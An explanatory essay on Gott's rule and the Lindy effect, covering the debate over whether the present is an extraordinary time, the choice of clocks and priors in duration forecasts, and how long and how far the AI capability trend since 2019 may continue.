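- **People.** The greatest playwright in history is equally likely to be any of the people who have lived, so the chance that he or she is alive now is about 7 per cent. Over a whole lifetime, which overlaps with more people, he puts it at about 10 per cent.
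- **Economic and technological advance.** Major inventions come out of other advances, so the chance that one falls within a period should depend on how much of all progress happened in that period.

The last clock, world output, is the hardest to interpret. Alexander puts it at about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and about $120 trillion now, so 66 per cent of all growth in output happened in deBoer's lifetime. But this measure weights every extra dollar equally, so a small improvement to a modern tractor, which adds 100 bushels to a harvest of 10,000, counts for more than the invention of farming, which might have added 90 bushels to a harvest of 10. Alexander therefore prefers a logarithmic scale, on which about 20 per cent of the growth happened in deBoer's lifetime.

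In response to deBoer's point about the slowdown, he repeats the calculation for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. On his rough reading of a published graph, the shares are 35 per cent in absolute terms and 15 per cent on a logarithmic scale. He settles on 15 per cent as the chance that the most exciting single advance so far fell within deBoer's lifetime.

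### From 15 to 30 per cent

To turn this into a forecast, Alexander uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a "singularity" as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. There have been two, and if each had a 15 per cent chance of falling within a given lifetime, the expected number per lifetime is 0.3. Alexander puts the chance of one in a lifetime at about 30 per cent, but 0.3 is an average count, and the chance of at least one is slightly lower, at 26 to 28 per cent. The forecast also assumes that the coming decades will hold as much growth, on a logarithmic scale, as past decades did.

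As a check, he notes that the last such change was three or four lifetimes ago. By Gott's rule, the chance of another within one lifetime is 1/(3 + 1), or 25 per cent, if three lifetimes have passed, and 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent, if four have.

The logarithmic share also depends on a start date. Output tripled in deBoer's lifetime. If one tripling is a fifth of all growth, there have been five triplings, and output must have started at about $0.5 trillion a year. The few million people who lived before farming produced far less than that. If output started at a hundredth of that level, the share falls from 20 to 11 per cent. Still, the logarithmic share is not very sensitive to the starting level, since a hundredfold error reduces it by less than half.

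The people clock has the same weakness. DeBoer and Alexander both use 7 per cent for the share of all humans who are alive now. Ord says about 5 per cent in an interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *#72*, 2020). Bostrom's figure of 60 billion births would make it about 13 per cent with today's population of some eight billion, and he quotes the philosopher John Leslie as putting it at anything up to 30 per cent. The estimates differ mostly because the writers count different numbers of early humans.

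Ord's original argument appears in a comment under MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), part of a separate debate about how much influence people now have over the long-run future. Ord treats *Homo sapiens* as 2,000 centuries old. Counting by centuries, a decisive event that has never happened has about a one in 2,000 chance of happening in the next one. He prefers a clock that "ticks as each lifetime ends", which gives a chance of about one in 20.

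MacAskill replied that Ord's answer depends heavily on where the count starts, and named six possible starting points, from the beginning of the information age back to the origin of mammals. Gott's rule gives a 29 per cent chance of the event within a century if the count starts with the Industrial Revolution, 250 years ago, but 2 per cent if it starts with civilisation, about 5,000 years ago.

Alexander warns that priors like the 30 per cent are easy to overturn. In his example, a random baby has a 0.05 per cent chance of being born in Los Angeles, but a baby who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should discard that number at once. He is also unsure about the chance that humanity ends within a lifetime. If it did, 7 per cent of all humans would have been alive to see it, but he points out that this figure measures how surprising the event would be and may not be the chance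 that it happens.

### DeBoer's answer

DeBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, does not defend using calendar time. He repeats that people are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones, and that human minds overrate their own period. He then adds a new objection, that Alexander's scheme would have given someone in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s just as much reason to think they lived in extraordinary times.

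That is true, but it is a weak objection. Someone in Britain in the 1810s was living through the Industrial Revolution, so they would have been right. And if the chance is 30 per cent per lifetime, we should expect nothing to happen in most lifetimes. The objection is stronger against the claim that the present is more important than all of those periods, which the 30 per cent figure can't support.

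DeBoer's main argument relies on the economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, which divides American history into a century of great change from 1870 to 1970 and a slower period since. He argues that if growth has already slowed once, nobody should assume it will continue exponentially. He imagines one American who travels from 1910 to 1960 and another who travels from 1960 to 2010. The first would find that most households had gained indoor plumbing, electric light, refrigerators, cars and telephones, while the second would find better versions of the same things.

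DeBoer's figures for infant deaths show how much the comparison depends on the scale. In his figures, the rate fell from about 150 per 1,000 births in the 1910s to 26 in 1960 and 6 in 2010. In absolute terms, it fell by 124 in the earlier period and 20 in the later one, so the earlier drop was about six times as large. In ratios, the rate fell by a factor of 5.8 and then by a factor of 4.3, which are fairly close. DeBoer has good reason to count lives in absolute terms. But if he did the same for economic output, most of the growth in history would fall within his own lifetime, which is the opposite of what he wants to show.

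The slowdown should lower the estimate. Alexander had already partly allowed for it by moving from the 20 per cent share for output to the 15 per cent share for productivity. A forecaster who expects growth to keep slowing should go lower still, because each coming decade would then add less to the clock. Even with these adjustments, the chance remains far above 0.033 per cent.

### Grounds for choosing a clock

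The best reason to prefer one clock over another is knowledge of what could end the process or bring about the event, because a clock suits the case if each tick brings roughly the same chance of that happening. Years suit asteroid impacts, which are about as likely in one year as in the next. Inventions depend on people working on them, so when the number of researchers or economic output is changing fast, either makes a better clock than years. If the gaps between discoveries stay roughly constant, as Alexander says they usually do, years work just as well. He makes an exception for AI, where the number of researchers has grown so fast that he expects the next discovery sooner than a count of years implies.

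Another ground for choosing a clock is how the observer came to be there. Gott saw the Berlin Wall on a random date because he was on holiday, so calendar time was the natural choice. A person wondering about the future of the species is not at a random date in its history, because far more people are alive now than in the Stone Age. This is Bostrom's reason for counting births. The two grounds conflict for human survival, because some dangers depend on how many years pass, while the number of observers depends on how many people are born.

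The choice of clock often doesn't matter. A Broadway play has about eight performances a week, so counting performances gives the same forecast as counting weeks. The choice also matters little for very young trends. When a trend is only one doubling old, the computation clock gives a median remaining time of a little over half the elapsed time, which is close to the calendar forecast given how wide the ranges are. The two forecasts differ more as the number of doublings grows.

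For the AI trend, the computation clock would make sense if something in fixed supply, such as money, electricity or data, were about to run out. But applying Gott's rule to that clock also assumes an even chance that the limit is less than twice what AI has already used, whatever that amount is. Forecasts based on this assumption have done badly. Someone who made one every six months from the start of 2020 to the middle of 2025 would have given the trend an even chance of ending within the next six months all 12 times, and it continued each time.

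That record is strong evidence for the calendar clock. Suppose someone gave the two clocks equal weight when the trend was a year old. The trend's chance of reaching age seven was one in seven under the calendar clock and about one in 4,000 under the computation clock, so by May 2026 the odds would be nearly 600 to one for the calendar. The calendar is still favored even though people only ask about trends that have lasted. Among trends that have doubled 14 times, very few can have had the even chance of stopping at each doubling that the computation clock implies, unless trends of that kind were far more common to begin with.

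The seven-year median for AI therefore still holds, but not for the reason Alexander gives. In Astral Codex Ten he presents it as the default for someone who treats the whole field as a mystery, but such a person would have no reason to count in years. If they gave the two clocks equal weight in May 2026 and ignored the record, their median would be about 16 months, and they would put the chance of the trend ending within two years at 58 per cent. Caves makes a related point when he limits Gott's rule to phenomena with no identifiable time scales. That excludes a trend that doubles every six months, because the doubling time is a time scale.

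No such record exists for deBoer's question. The two revolutions are strong evidence against using calendar time as the clock, but two events can't show whether people, output or productivity is the better clock, or whether output belongs on an absolute or a logarithmic scale. Alexander's 15 per cent rests on his judgment that a tractor matters less than farming. Most people would agree with him, but they could still reasonably put the chance of another change on that scale within a lifetime anywhere from about 10 to 40 per cent.

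## What prior the calculation depends on

Gott's rule can give a bad answer even when the forecaster has settled on a start date and a clock. In his 2000 paper, Caves imagines a prisoner whose captors say they will start a timer at some point in the next 24 hours, and that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes later. They drug the prisoner, who wakes to find that the timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives an even chance that the gas is at least 20 minutes away, but the prisoner knows it is ten minutes away. In another example, a stranger is celebrating her 50th birthday, and the rule gives her an even chance of passing 100 and a one-in-three chance of passing 150.

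The rule fails here because the prisoner and the party guests already know how long such things last. Caves argues that in every case, once forecasters know the age, their forecast depends only on their prior over total durations, not on the typical-moment assumption.

### Plays picked at random and plays of a known age

An imaginary theatre district with only two kinds of play shows why. Every week one flop opens and runs for 10 weeks, and one hit opens and runs for 100. On any evening, 10 flops and 100 hits are running. A visitor who picks one of the 110 at random has an even chance of catching it in the first half of its run, because 5 of the flops and 50 of the hits are in their first half.

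If she then asks how old the play is, the even chance usually disappears.

| Age of the play | Plays of that age still running | Chance of lasting at least as long again |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | One flop and one hit | 100% |
| 8 weeks | One flop and one hit | 50% |
| 30 weeks | One hit | 100% |
| 70 weeks | One hit | 0% |

Over all 110 plays, the chance averages one half, which agrees with Gott's rule. At a particular age, the chance depends on how many flops and hits have lasted that long, and the rule is correct at eight weeks only by coincidence.

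Caves drew a diagram of this in 2008 because he thought researchers citing his first paper had not understood it. He lists five such papers, the earliest by Ledford, Marriott and Crowder in 2001. The diagram's horizontal axis is the time a process has already lasted, and the vertical axis is the time it has left, so every process in progress is a point. Processes with the same total duration lie on a diagonal line that slopes down from left to right, because their time past and time left add up to the same number.

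1. The typical-moment assumption spreads the points evenly along each diagonal.
2. Draw a line from the origin along which the future is *Y* times the past. It cuts every diagonal in the same proportion and leaves a share of 1/(1 + *Y*) above it.
3. This share is the same on every diagonal, so it holds for the whole graph, however common long and short durations are. This is Gott's rule.
4. Learning the age restricts the forecaster to one vertical line, where every point has the same past.
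5. Points on a vertical line belong to different diagonals. How densely they lie depends on how common each total duration is, and the even spread along the diagonals has no bearing on that.

The forecaster takes the prior, removes every duration shorter than the age, and scales up the rest so the probabilities add up to one. In Caves's view, Gott's reasoning at the Berlin Wall would have been sound if he had not known when the wall went up. Because Gott did know, Caves argues, his visit came at a special time, eight years after the wall was built. Caves also calls it a "dead give-away" that Gott's rule gives the same answer whatever the prior, because without further information a forecast can only come from the prior.

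### Right on average and wrong in the particular case

Ord reaches a similar result with a different argument. He imagines someone who estimates, in every year of each person's life, that the person will live as many more years as they already have. Half of these estimates are too low and half are too high, however long the lives are, so in this sense the estimate is always well calibrated.

Estimating that something will last "as long again" can still be very inaccurate. For someone who dies at 80, the estimate of remaining life is 60 years too low at age 10 and 60 years too high at age 70, and its average error over the whole life is 40 years. The median remaining life from a mortality table also errs equally often in each direction, but its errors are much smaller. Ord shows that the "as long again" estimate matches the true median at every age only when durations follow a Pareto distribution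 with an α of 1.

The estimate is therefore guaranteed to have an even chance of being right only when people ask at random moments in the lives of the things they ask about. The share of seven-year-old trends that last another seven years could be anywhere from none to all, and the estimate could still be calibrated over all ages.

### The repair by Buch and Gott

In a 1994 letter to *Nature*, P. Buch pointed out that Gott had inferred the total duration from the age without using a prior. Buch gave a version with a prior, which Gott endorsed in his reply. In the version below, *a* is the age and *T* is the total duration.

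1. **Prior.** Before learning the age, the forecaster gives each total duration a probability density proportional to 1/*T*. Every tenfold range then gets the same probability, so a duration of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100 years.
2. **Likelihood.** If the process lasts *T* in all and the present could fall anywhere in it, the chance of catching it at exactly age *a* is proportional to 1/*T*. It is zero if *T* is less than *a*.
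3. **Posterior.** Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/*T*² for every duration longer than *a*. For the probabilities to add up to one, it has to be *a*/*T*².
4. **Forecast.** The area under this curve beyond (1 + *Y*) × *a* is 1/(1 + *Y*), which is Gott's rule.

Statisticians call the 1/*T* prior the Jeffreys prior and use it when they don't know the scale of a quantity. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proved that it is the only scale-invariant prior.

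Buch objected that the probabilities in this prior add up to infinity. Gott answered that the posterior adds up to one, and Caves accepts that answer. Monton and Kierland add that real forecasters put a ceiling on durations, for example by assuming that a geyser won't outlast the sun. A high ceiling changes the estimate little. If no trend can last more than 100 years in total, the median remaining time for a seven-year-old trend falls from 7 years to 6.1, but with a ceiling of 30 years it falls to 4.4.

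### Long runs are easier to catch

Caves calls this derivation "dead wrong", and the theatre district shows the mistake he has in mind. Suppose the visitor knows that flops and hits open equally often, and she learns that the play in front of her is eight weeks old. The odds that it is a flop are even, because exactly one flop and one hit in the district are eight weeks old. She would wrongly get odds of ten to one if she took half and half as her prior and then updated on the chance of catching a play in a particular week of its run, which is 1/10 for a flop and 1/100 for a hit.

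She went wrong by starting from the mix of plays that open instead of the mix that are running. Hits stay open ten times as long, so on any evening they outnumber flops by ten to one. If she starts from those odds, learning the play's age brings them back to even. In general, finding a process in progress multiplies the prior by *T*, and learning its age multiplies it by 1/*T*. The two factors cancel, leaving the original prior with durations shorter than the observed age removed.

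To end with Gott's 1/*T*², the forecaster therefore has to start with 1/*T*² as the prior for all processes of the kind. This prior makes long durations much rarer than the Jeffreys prior does, because each tenfold range of durations gets a tenth of the probability of the one before. A forecaster who starts with 1/*T* instead also ends with 1/*T*, and no forecast is possible because the area under that curve is infinite beyond any age.

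Caves agrees that 1/*T*² is special because it is the only prior that gives the same forecasts when the past and the future stretch by the same factor. It therefore suits someone who sees no natural time scale in either direction, and for that person, he says, Gott's rule is the "best bet". He thinks such cases are uncommon, because most things that people make have easily identified time scales. For example, political institutions depend on the loyalty of a generation, and a new play's run depends on its reviews, the patience of its backers and when its star leaves.

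In his 2000 paper, Caves works this out for the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. He uses a human lifetime, about 60 years, as the relevant timescale and compares three hazard rates.

| Hazard rate | Chance of more than 123 further years | Chance of more than 492 further years |
|---|---|---|
| One divided by the age (Gott's rule) | 50% | 20% |
| Falling with age, but more slowly than in Gott's rule | 31% | 2.9% |
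| Constant, at one in 60 a year | 13% | 0.03% |

The middle row is a compromise in which a long record still raises the journal's chance of surviving. Caves defends using some time scale, but not these particular numbers. He was confident enough to offer Gott bets on the lifespans of his colleagues' dogs. The three forecasts differ much more over five centuries than over one, so neglecting a time scale distorts the long end of the range most.

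### Which processes the prior describes

*Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001) argued that some versions of Gott's argument conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument assumes without justification that humanity will not last for ever. But five years later, Monton and Kierland defended the core of the argument against Caves and the physicist Ken Olum, who had made a similar objection.

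They first say that Caves treats as universal a rule that Gott meant for cases without data. In his 1994 reply to Buch, Gott had already made an exception for atoms of a known kind. Caves knew of that reply, but points out that Gott also applied the rule to newspapers, governments and New York plays, which people know a good deal about.

Their main answer is that Gott's 1/*T* prior could describe the processes running now instead of all processes that ever exist. In the theatre district, this means starting from 10 flops and 100 hits, which makes the calculation correct. They say that rationality doesn't require either reading, but they find it reasonable to assume ignorance of scale for running processes, because the geysers a traveller meets are all running.

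This answer saves Buch and Gott's calculation and shows that the disagreement is small. A 1/*T* prior for running processes and a 1/*T*² prior for all processes express the same belief, so Caves's rule for someone who sees no time scale and Monton and Kierland's rule for someone ignorant about geysers give identical forecasts. Neither side can derive the forecast from the typical-moment assumption alone.

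Monton and Kierland also argue that the two factors might not cancel if a forecaster knows something about when processes start or when people come across them. This argument is weaker, because such knowledge changes the forecast only if the starting date is linked to the duration, or if people are more likely to notice a process when little of it is left. If ten times as many plays opened last year as in any other year, for example, more plays of that age would be running, but the mix of flops and hits among them would be the same, so the forecast wouldn't change.

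Their paper also separates the direction of the effect from its size. They call it a "Gott-like shift" when a greater age justifies a longer forecast, even if the amount differs from Gott's rule. A couple married for many years will probably stay together longer than a couple married for a few weeks, but a stranger who passes a wedding one minute after the vows should not give the marriage an even chance of ending in the next minute. For adult lifespans, a greater age justifies a shorter forecast. The prior determines whether age lengthens the forecast, shortens it or leaves it unchanged.

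### Whether ignorance can supply a prior

The philosopher Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, objects to choosing any of these priors without data. He treats the claim that the present is a random draw from the life of a process as a factual claim with testable predictions. Gott usually checked only whether the end fell inside his 95 per cent range. Sober compares this to testing whether a coin is fair by checking whether 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads.

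Sober prefers to test the whole distribution. By Gott's rule, one in forty repressive regimes that have lasted 50 years should last more than another 1,950 years. One in forty eight-year-old barriers that divide a people, like the Berlin Wall, should stand for another 312 years or more. Sober doubts both, and most readers will agree, but he acknowledges that he is betting and has not counted any cases. Both examples also concern the far end of the range, where a rule can be wrong and still give a reasonable median.

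Sober's evidence on species is better. The biologist Leigh Van Valen found in 1973 that, within various groups of organisms, the chance that a genus or family dies out doesn't depend on how long it has existed. Van Valen proposed that this happens because species have to keep evolving just to keep up with a changing environment, so they become neither safer nor more fragile as they age. Gott's rule, by contrast, implies that older species will probably outlast younger ones. Sober concedes that Van Valen's data cover genera and families, not species, and that the comparisons are within groups.

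Sober also discusses an objection that S. Goodman made in 1994. Someone with no idea how many years a process will last also has no idea about the square root of that number. Spreading probability evenly over the years gives a different forecast from spreading it evenly over the square roots, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the duration has no reason to prefer either. Gott replied that his principle is one of the valid ways to treat possibilities as equally likely, but Sober thinks he gives no good reason for this claim.

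Where data are missing, Sober says, "you should go out and get some". Monton and Kierland reply that if he uses no prior until then, he should be no more surprised to see a geyser stop after millions of years than after a few seconds. They don't call this irrational, but they doubt that anyone could consistently reason this way in practice. Sober is right that the prior is a claim about the world, but someone who needs a forecast today can't wait for the data. That person can still work out what their prior implies about how long such things usually last and ask whether that is believable.

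### An unknown but constant hazard rate

Ord shows that a forecaster can reach Gott's rule from assumptions that are easier to judge than a prior over durations. In Laplace's urn, after a run of *n* white balls, the median number of further white balls before the run ends is about *n*, even though the urn never changes. Ord extends this to continuous time by supposing that a process has a constant hazard rate *k*, and that the forecaster knows only that *k* lies between 0 and *K* and treats every value as equally likely.

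1. For a known *k*, the chance of surviving to age *t* is e^(−*kt*).
2. Averaging this over all values of *k* gives a chance of (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*).
3. Once *Kt* is well above 1, the exponential term is close to zero, and the chance is about 1/(*Kt*).
4. Doubling the age therefore halves the chance of getting there, so the median remaining time equals the age.

As with the atom of an unknown kind, the forecast lengthens with age only because survival is evidence against high hazard rates. A trend with a rate of 0.5 a year has a 3 per cent chance of reaching the age of seven, and one with a rate of 0.05 has a 70 per cent chance. If the two rates seemed equally likely at the start, the lower one is 23 times as likely after seven years of survival. Expected remaining life also rises with age in a population whose members have different constant rates, because the fragile ones tend to die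 first. Van Valen's finding is therefore compatible with a Lindy effect among species in general, because if extinction rates are constant within each group but differ between groups, older species will tend to belong to the safer groups.

Ord's assumption also leads to the prior that Caves requires, since a survival chance of 1/(*Kt*) corresponds to a density that falls as 1/*T*². This prior adds up to one, so Buch's objection doesn't apply to it.

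The result depends heavily on what "every value equally likely" refers to. Suppose the hazard rate of a seven-year-old trend lies between 0.001 and 1 a year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the median remaining time is about seven years. If every tenfold range of rates is equally likely, it is about 60 years. This is a practical form of Goodman's objection. The second choice is at least as natural for someone who has no idea of the scale.

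The two priors differ in how many short-lived trends they assume. With equal weight on every rate, about 90 per cent of all trends that start have a hazard rate above 0.1 a year, so most of them last less than ten years. With equal weight on each tenfold range, only a third have a rate that high. The seven-year median for AI therefore relies on the belief that most such trends end early, which is plausible but comes from experience and does not follow from ignorance alone. If the second prior describes only the trends running now, the median is again about seven years, because long-lived trends are over-represented among them. Caves disagrees with Monton and Kierland on this same question of whether the prior describes all trends that start or only those running now.

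### Hazard rates that rise or have a floor

Most things wear out, so Ord asks what happens if the hazard rate changes with age. He first lets it follow a power of time, *k* × *t*^β, with *k* again unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *K*. The chance of survival then falls as a power of the age with exponent α = β + 1. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to age, α is 2, as in Taleb's version of Lindy's law. The Lindy effect is weaker, but the forecast still grows with age, because survival is evidence that this example is unusually sturdy, and that outweighs the wear.

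The effect disappears if the hazard rate rises exponentially. Ord suggests that this is why human lifespans don't show it, since the human death rate rises roughly exponentially in later life. If a trend's hazard rate doubles every six months from an unknown starting level, the median remaining time is about six months at every age, so survival doesn't lengthen the forecast. The computation clock gives the same forecast, because a hazard rate that rises with total computation also doubles every six months. The trend has already survived 14 such doublings, which is as strong evidence against this assumption as it was against the clock.

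The Lindy effect also fades if the hazard rate can't be arbitrarily close to zero. If every rate from 0.05 to 1 a year is equally likely, the median remaining time is 4.3 years for a 7-year-old trend and 8.5 years for a 28-year-old one, and it stays below 14 years at any age. This matters in practice because a war, a financial crisis or a new law could interrupt almost any trend.

### Mean, median and the random walk

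As Ord reports, Iddo Eliazar showed in 2017 that if the mean or median remaining time is always the same multiple of the age, the durations must follow a Pareto distribution. If the mean is always *p* times the age, then α = 1 + 1/*p*. If the median is always *q* times the age, then α = ln 2/ln(1 + *q*). Setting *p* or *q* to 1 gives the two versions of "Lindy's law".

Ord also describes a mechanism that Taleb proposed in 2021. Each thing starts with the same health or robustness, which then drifts at random, and the thing ends when its robustness falls below a threshold. Something that has lasted a long time has probably drifted well above the threshold. This mechanism gives an α of 1/2 and a median remaining time of three times the age.

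The table compares these cases for a seven-year-old trend.

| α | One way it can arise | Median remaining time | Mean remaining time | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Robustness drifts at random | 21 years | Infinite | 12% |
| 1 | Constant hazard rate of unknown size | 7 years | Infinite | 22% |
| 2 | Hazard rate of unknown size that rises in proportion to age | 2.9 years | 7 years | 40% |
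| 3 | Hazard rate of unknown size that rises with the square of the age | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 53% |

Taleb attributes the Lindy effect to things growing stronger as they age, but the exponent behind his version, α = 2, can also come from things that steadily wear out. We therefore can't tell from the observed exponent whether the things are getting stronger.

### What the conditions mean for a trend

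Ord distinguishes two kinds of Lindy effect. The empirical kind appears in recorded lifespans, and anyone with enough records can test it. The epistemic kind is a property of a forecaster's beliefs, and can be judged only by whether the prior, the model and the evidence justify it. Books and buildings can show the empirical kind, because people have made many of them and most have gone out of print or fallen down. A book that has stayed in print has kept selling, and an old building has sound materials or people who want to maintain it.

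The 2019 AI trend is a single case, so a forecast from its age has to be epistemic. The closest equivalent to the stock of old books would be a list of other fast technological trends with their durations, including the ones that fizzled out. Without such a list, the forecaster has to decide whether a trend's hazard rate is likely to rise, fall or stay constant as the trend ages.

Several of Ord's conditions have a plausible counterpart.

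- **A constant rate** fits a trend that ends mainly through outside events. It also fits a field where money and researchers grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, much like Van Valen's species. The median is then about seven years, provided that low rates are possible.
- **A falling rate** fits a trend whose success attracts more investment and talent, which makes it harder to stop. The median would be longer than seven years.
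- **A slowly rising rate** fits a field where each advance is harder than the last and effort doesn't keep up. The median could be three years or less.
- **An exponentially rising rate** fits a trend that depends on a fixed stock of something and uses it up ever faster. Its age would then be no reason to expect it to continue.

The last condition hardly applies to a book, which doesn't use up anything scarce by staying in print, but it does apply to a trend that needs more chips, power and money every year. The trend's record is evidence against a hazard rate that has climbed steadily since 2019, but not against one that has stayed near zero and will jump when spending or electricity reaches a limit. Such a trend would be like the prisoner's timer, which had no chance of going off in its first 29 minutes. Seven years of survival show that the limit was not low enough to stop the trend already,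 but they are no evidence about which of the higher limits is the real one.

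## From remaining time to remaining change

Gott's rule forecasts how long a trend will last. Forecasting how much AI will change in that time also requires knowing the shape of the growth curve, because the halfway point in time is usually not the halfway point of the change. The two coincide when a quantity grows by the same amount each year, but AI abilities have grown by multiples.

### An exponential that stops

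Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for seven years, so that it is now 2⁷, or 128, times its starting level. If Gott's median is exactly right, it will keep doubling for another seven years and finish at 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times its starting level. The present level is then only 0.8 per cent of the final one. Half the time has passed, but more than 99 per cent of the growth is still to come, and about half of the total growth will come in the last year.

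The uncertainty grows in the same way. A 50 per cent range of 2.3 to 21 more years means anything from a fivefold to a two-million-fold rise.

Small differences in the estimated growth rate also produce large differences in the remaining change. Estimates of the doubling time for AI task length range from five to seven months. Over seven more years, a five-month doubling time gives 16.8 doublings and a roughly 114,000-fold rise, while a seven-month one gives 12 doublings and a 4,096-fold rise. Two forecasters who agree on when the trend will end can therefore differ by a factor of 28 on how much growth remains.

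### A logistic curve

The answer is very different for a trend that flattens gradually. A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so the calculation needs cut-off points. Suppose the present is equally likely to be any moment between the curve reaching 1 per cent and 99 per cent of its ceiling, and let *f* be the share reached so far.

1. On a logistic curve, the ratio of the filled part to the unfilled part, *f*/(1 − *f*), grows exponentially. Equal stretches of time multiply it by equal factors.
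2. The ratio is 1/99 at the start and 99 at the end, so the whole stretch multiplies it by 99 × 99 = 9,801.
3. A quarter of the time multiplies it by the fourth root of 9,801, which is about 9.95. The ratio after the first quarter is 9.95/99, or 1/9.95.
4. Solving for *f* gives 1/(1 + 9.95), or 9.1 per cent of the ceiling. By symmetry, the last quarter begins at 90.9 per cent.
5. At least an eightfold rise remains if *f* is 1/8 or less, which means a ratio of 1/7 or less. Getting from 1/99 to 1/7 takes a factor of 99/7, or 14.1.
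6. The share of the time this takes is ln 14.1/ln 9,801 = 2.65/9.19, or 29 per cent.

The middle half of the time therefore covers the climb from about 9 to about 91 per cent of the ceiling. The median remaining rise is a doubling, with a 29 per cent chance of at least an eightfold rise and a 25 per cent chance of a further rise of less than a tenth. Widening the stretch to run from 0.01 to 99.99 per cent of the ceiling raises the 29 per cent to 39 but leaves the median unchanged.

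So an observer halfway through the time could have a 128-fold rise ahead or a twofold one, depending on the curve. Evidence about the growth rate can narrow this down. On a logistic curve, growth has slowed by 10 per cent at a tenth of the ceiling. If an observer's data are good enough to reveal this slowdown but show none, the present must be below that point, and at least a tenfold rise remains. If every moment between 1 and 10 per cent of the ceiling is equally likely, the median remaining rise is about 31-fold.

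### Why early data don't show the ceiling

That reasoning gives a minimum for the ceiling but no maximum. The next table shows four quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year. One has no ceiling, and the other three follow logistic curves.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 128.0 | 126.4 | 113.6 |
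| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 929 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 16,120 | 6,210 | 943 |

At year seven, a measurement error of 2 per cent is enough to hide the difference between a ceiling of 10,000 and no ceiling. The curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is 11 per cent below the pure exponential, but an exponential that doubles every 12.3 months instead of every 12 would be at the same level that year. By year 14, the highest of the four curves is 17 times the lowest.

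*Trying to fit a logistic curve* reports a simulation of estimating the ceiling from noisy data. The true ceiling was 1, and each run used 16 random points. The fitting software found no answer when the points went up to only 12 per cent of the ceiling, or only to the halfway mark. With points up to 88 per cent of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to 95 per cent, from 0.90 to 1.18. The early data were especially hard to fit because the noise was as large as 5 per cent of the ceiling, while the first points were below 1 per cent of it. But even with 10,000 early points, a reader could estimate only the growth rate precisely, and the ceiling and the date of the midpoint stayed very uncertain.

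*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also reports that data that stop partway up the curve determine the growth rate and the starting level well but leave an extremely wide range for the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) concludes that forecasts from fitted S-curves tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, to after it.

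A deeper difficulty is that early data may not show what will eventually slow the growth, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains using the logistic equation. A quantity *N* with ceiling *L* grows at the rate *kN*(1 − *N*/*L*), where *kN* produces the exponential and the bracket is a damping term that shrinks towards zero as *N* approaches *L*. Three noise-free points would determine the whole curve, but only if the damping has exactly this form. In a real process, it might be weaker at first, or absent until some limit takes hold, and then even perfect early data would contain no trace of it. The post gives the example of a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If the general public behaves differently, early sales don't show how many people will eventually buy it.

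Knowing that growth will flatten is not enough to predict how high it will go. On a logistic curve with a known present level and doubling time, the date of the midpoint determines the ceiling. If the midpoint is *m* doubling times away, the ceiling is 1 + 2^*m* times the present level. For a quantity that doubles yearly, a midpoint seven years away means a ceiling 129 times the present level, and a midpoint eight years away means 257 times. Gott's 50 per cent range for the midpoint, 2.3 to 21 years away, gives a ceiling between about six and two million times the present level.

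Sometimes we know the ceiling from something other than the early data. For example, a disease can't infect more people than live in the town. The post suggests drawing the pure exponential up to the ceiling and then guessing how much later the real turning point will come. On a logistic curve there is no lag, because the exponential reaches the ceiling just as the logistic curve reaches half of it, which is its turning point. In the table, the exponential passes 1,000 shortly before year ten, when the curve with that ceiling is at about 500.

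### When one curve follows another

Even a real ceiling may not stop the trend, because it applies to one technology and the trend may continue with another. Alexander uses the airspeed record to make this point, and the record has enough dated entries to check how the ceiling and the trend differ.

The first official air speed record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. Propeller aircraft had raised it to 755 km/h by April 1939. Propellers were then near their limit, because shock waves form around the blades as they approach the speed of sound. In 2017 the fastest piston-engined aircraft in level flight was only 13 per cent faster. But a jet took the record to 976 km/h in 1945, and jets raised it to 3,530 km/h by 1976. An engineer who forecast in 1939 that propeller aircraft would soon stop getting faster would have been right, but would have been wrong by a factor of nearly five to conclude that the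 record would stop rising too.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that the record grew by an average of 16 mph (26 km/h) a year until 1956. That year a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record that the earlier trend would have taken 19 more years to reach. From then until 1965 the average was 129 mph (208 km/h) a year. More than half of the final speed was therefore added in under ten years, late in the trend. In 1941, halfway in time between the first record and the last, the official record was still at 21 per cent of its final level.

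The growth rate was no guide to when growth would end. The record rose faster between 1956 and 1965 than ever before, then by only 6 per cent over the next eleven years, and has not risen since 1976. An observer in 1965 looking for the gradual slowdown of a logistic curve would have found acceleration instead. Extrapolation was just as misleading. *PREDICTION* quotes a May 1961 article in which the writer G. Harry Stine graphed vehicle speeds and projected that crewed vehicles would be able to reach near-infinite speeds by 1982.

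The accuracy of Gott's rule for the speed record depended on when it was applied. In April 1939 the record was 32 years old, which gives a median end in 1971, five years too early. In 1965 it was 58 years old, which gives 2023, although only eleven years and a few per cent of speed remained. For propellers in 1939, the rule would have predicted 32 more years of progress when almost none was left.

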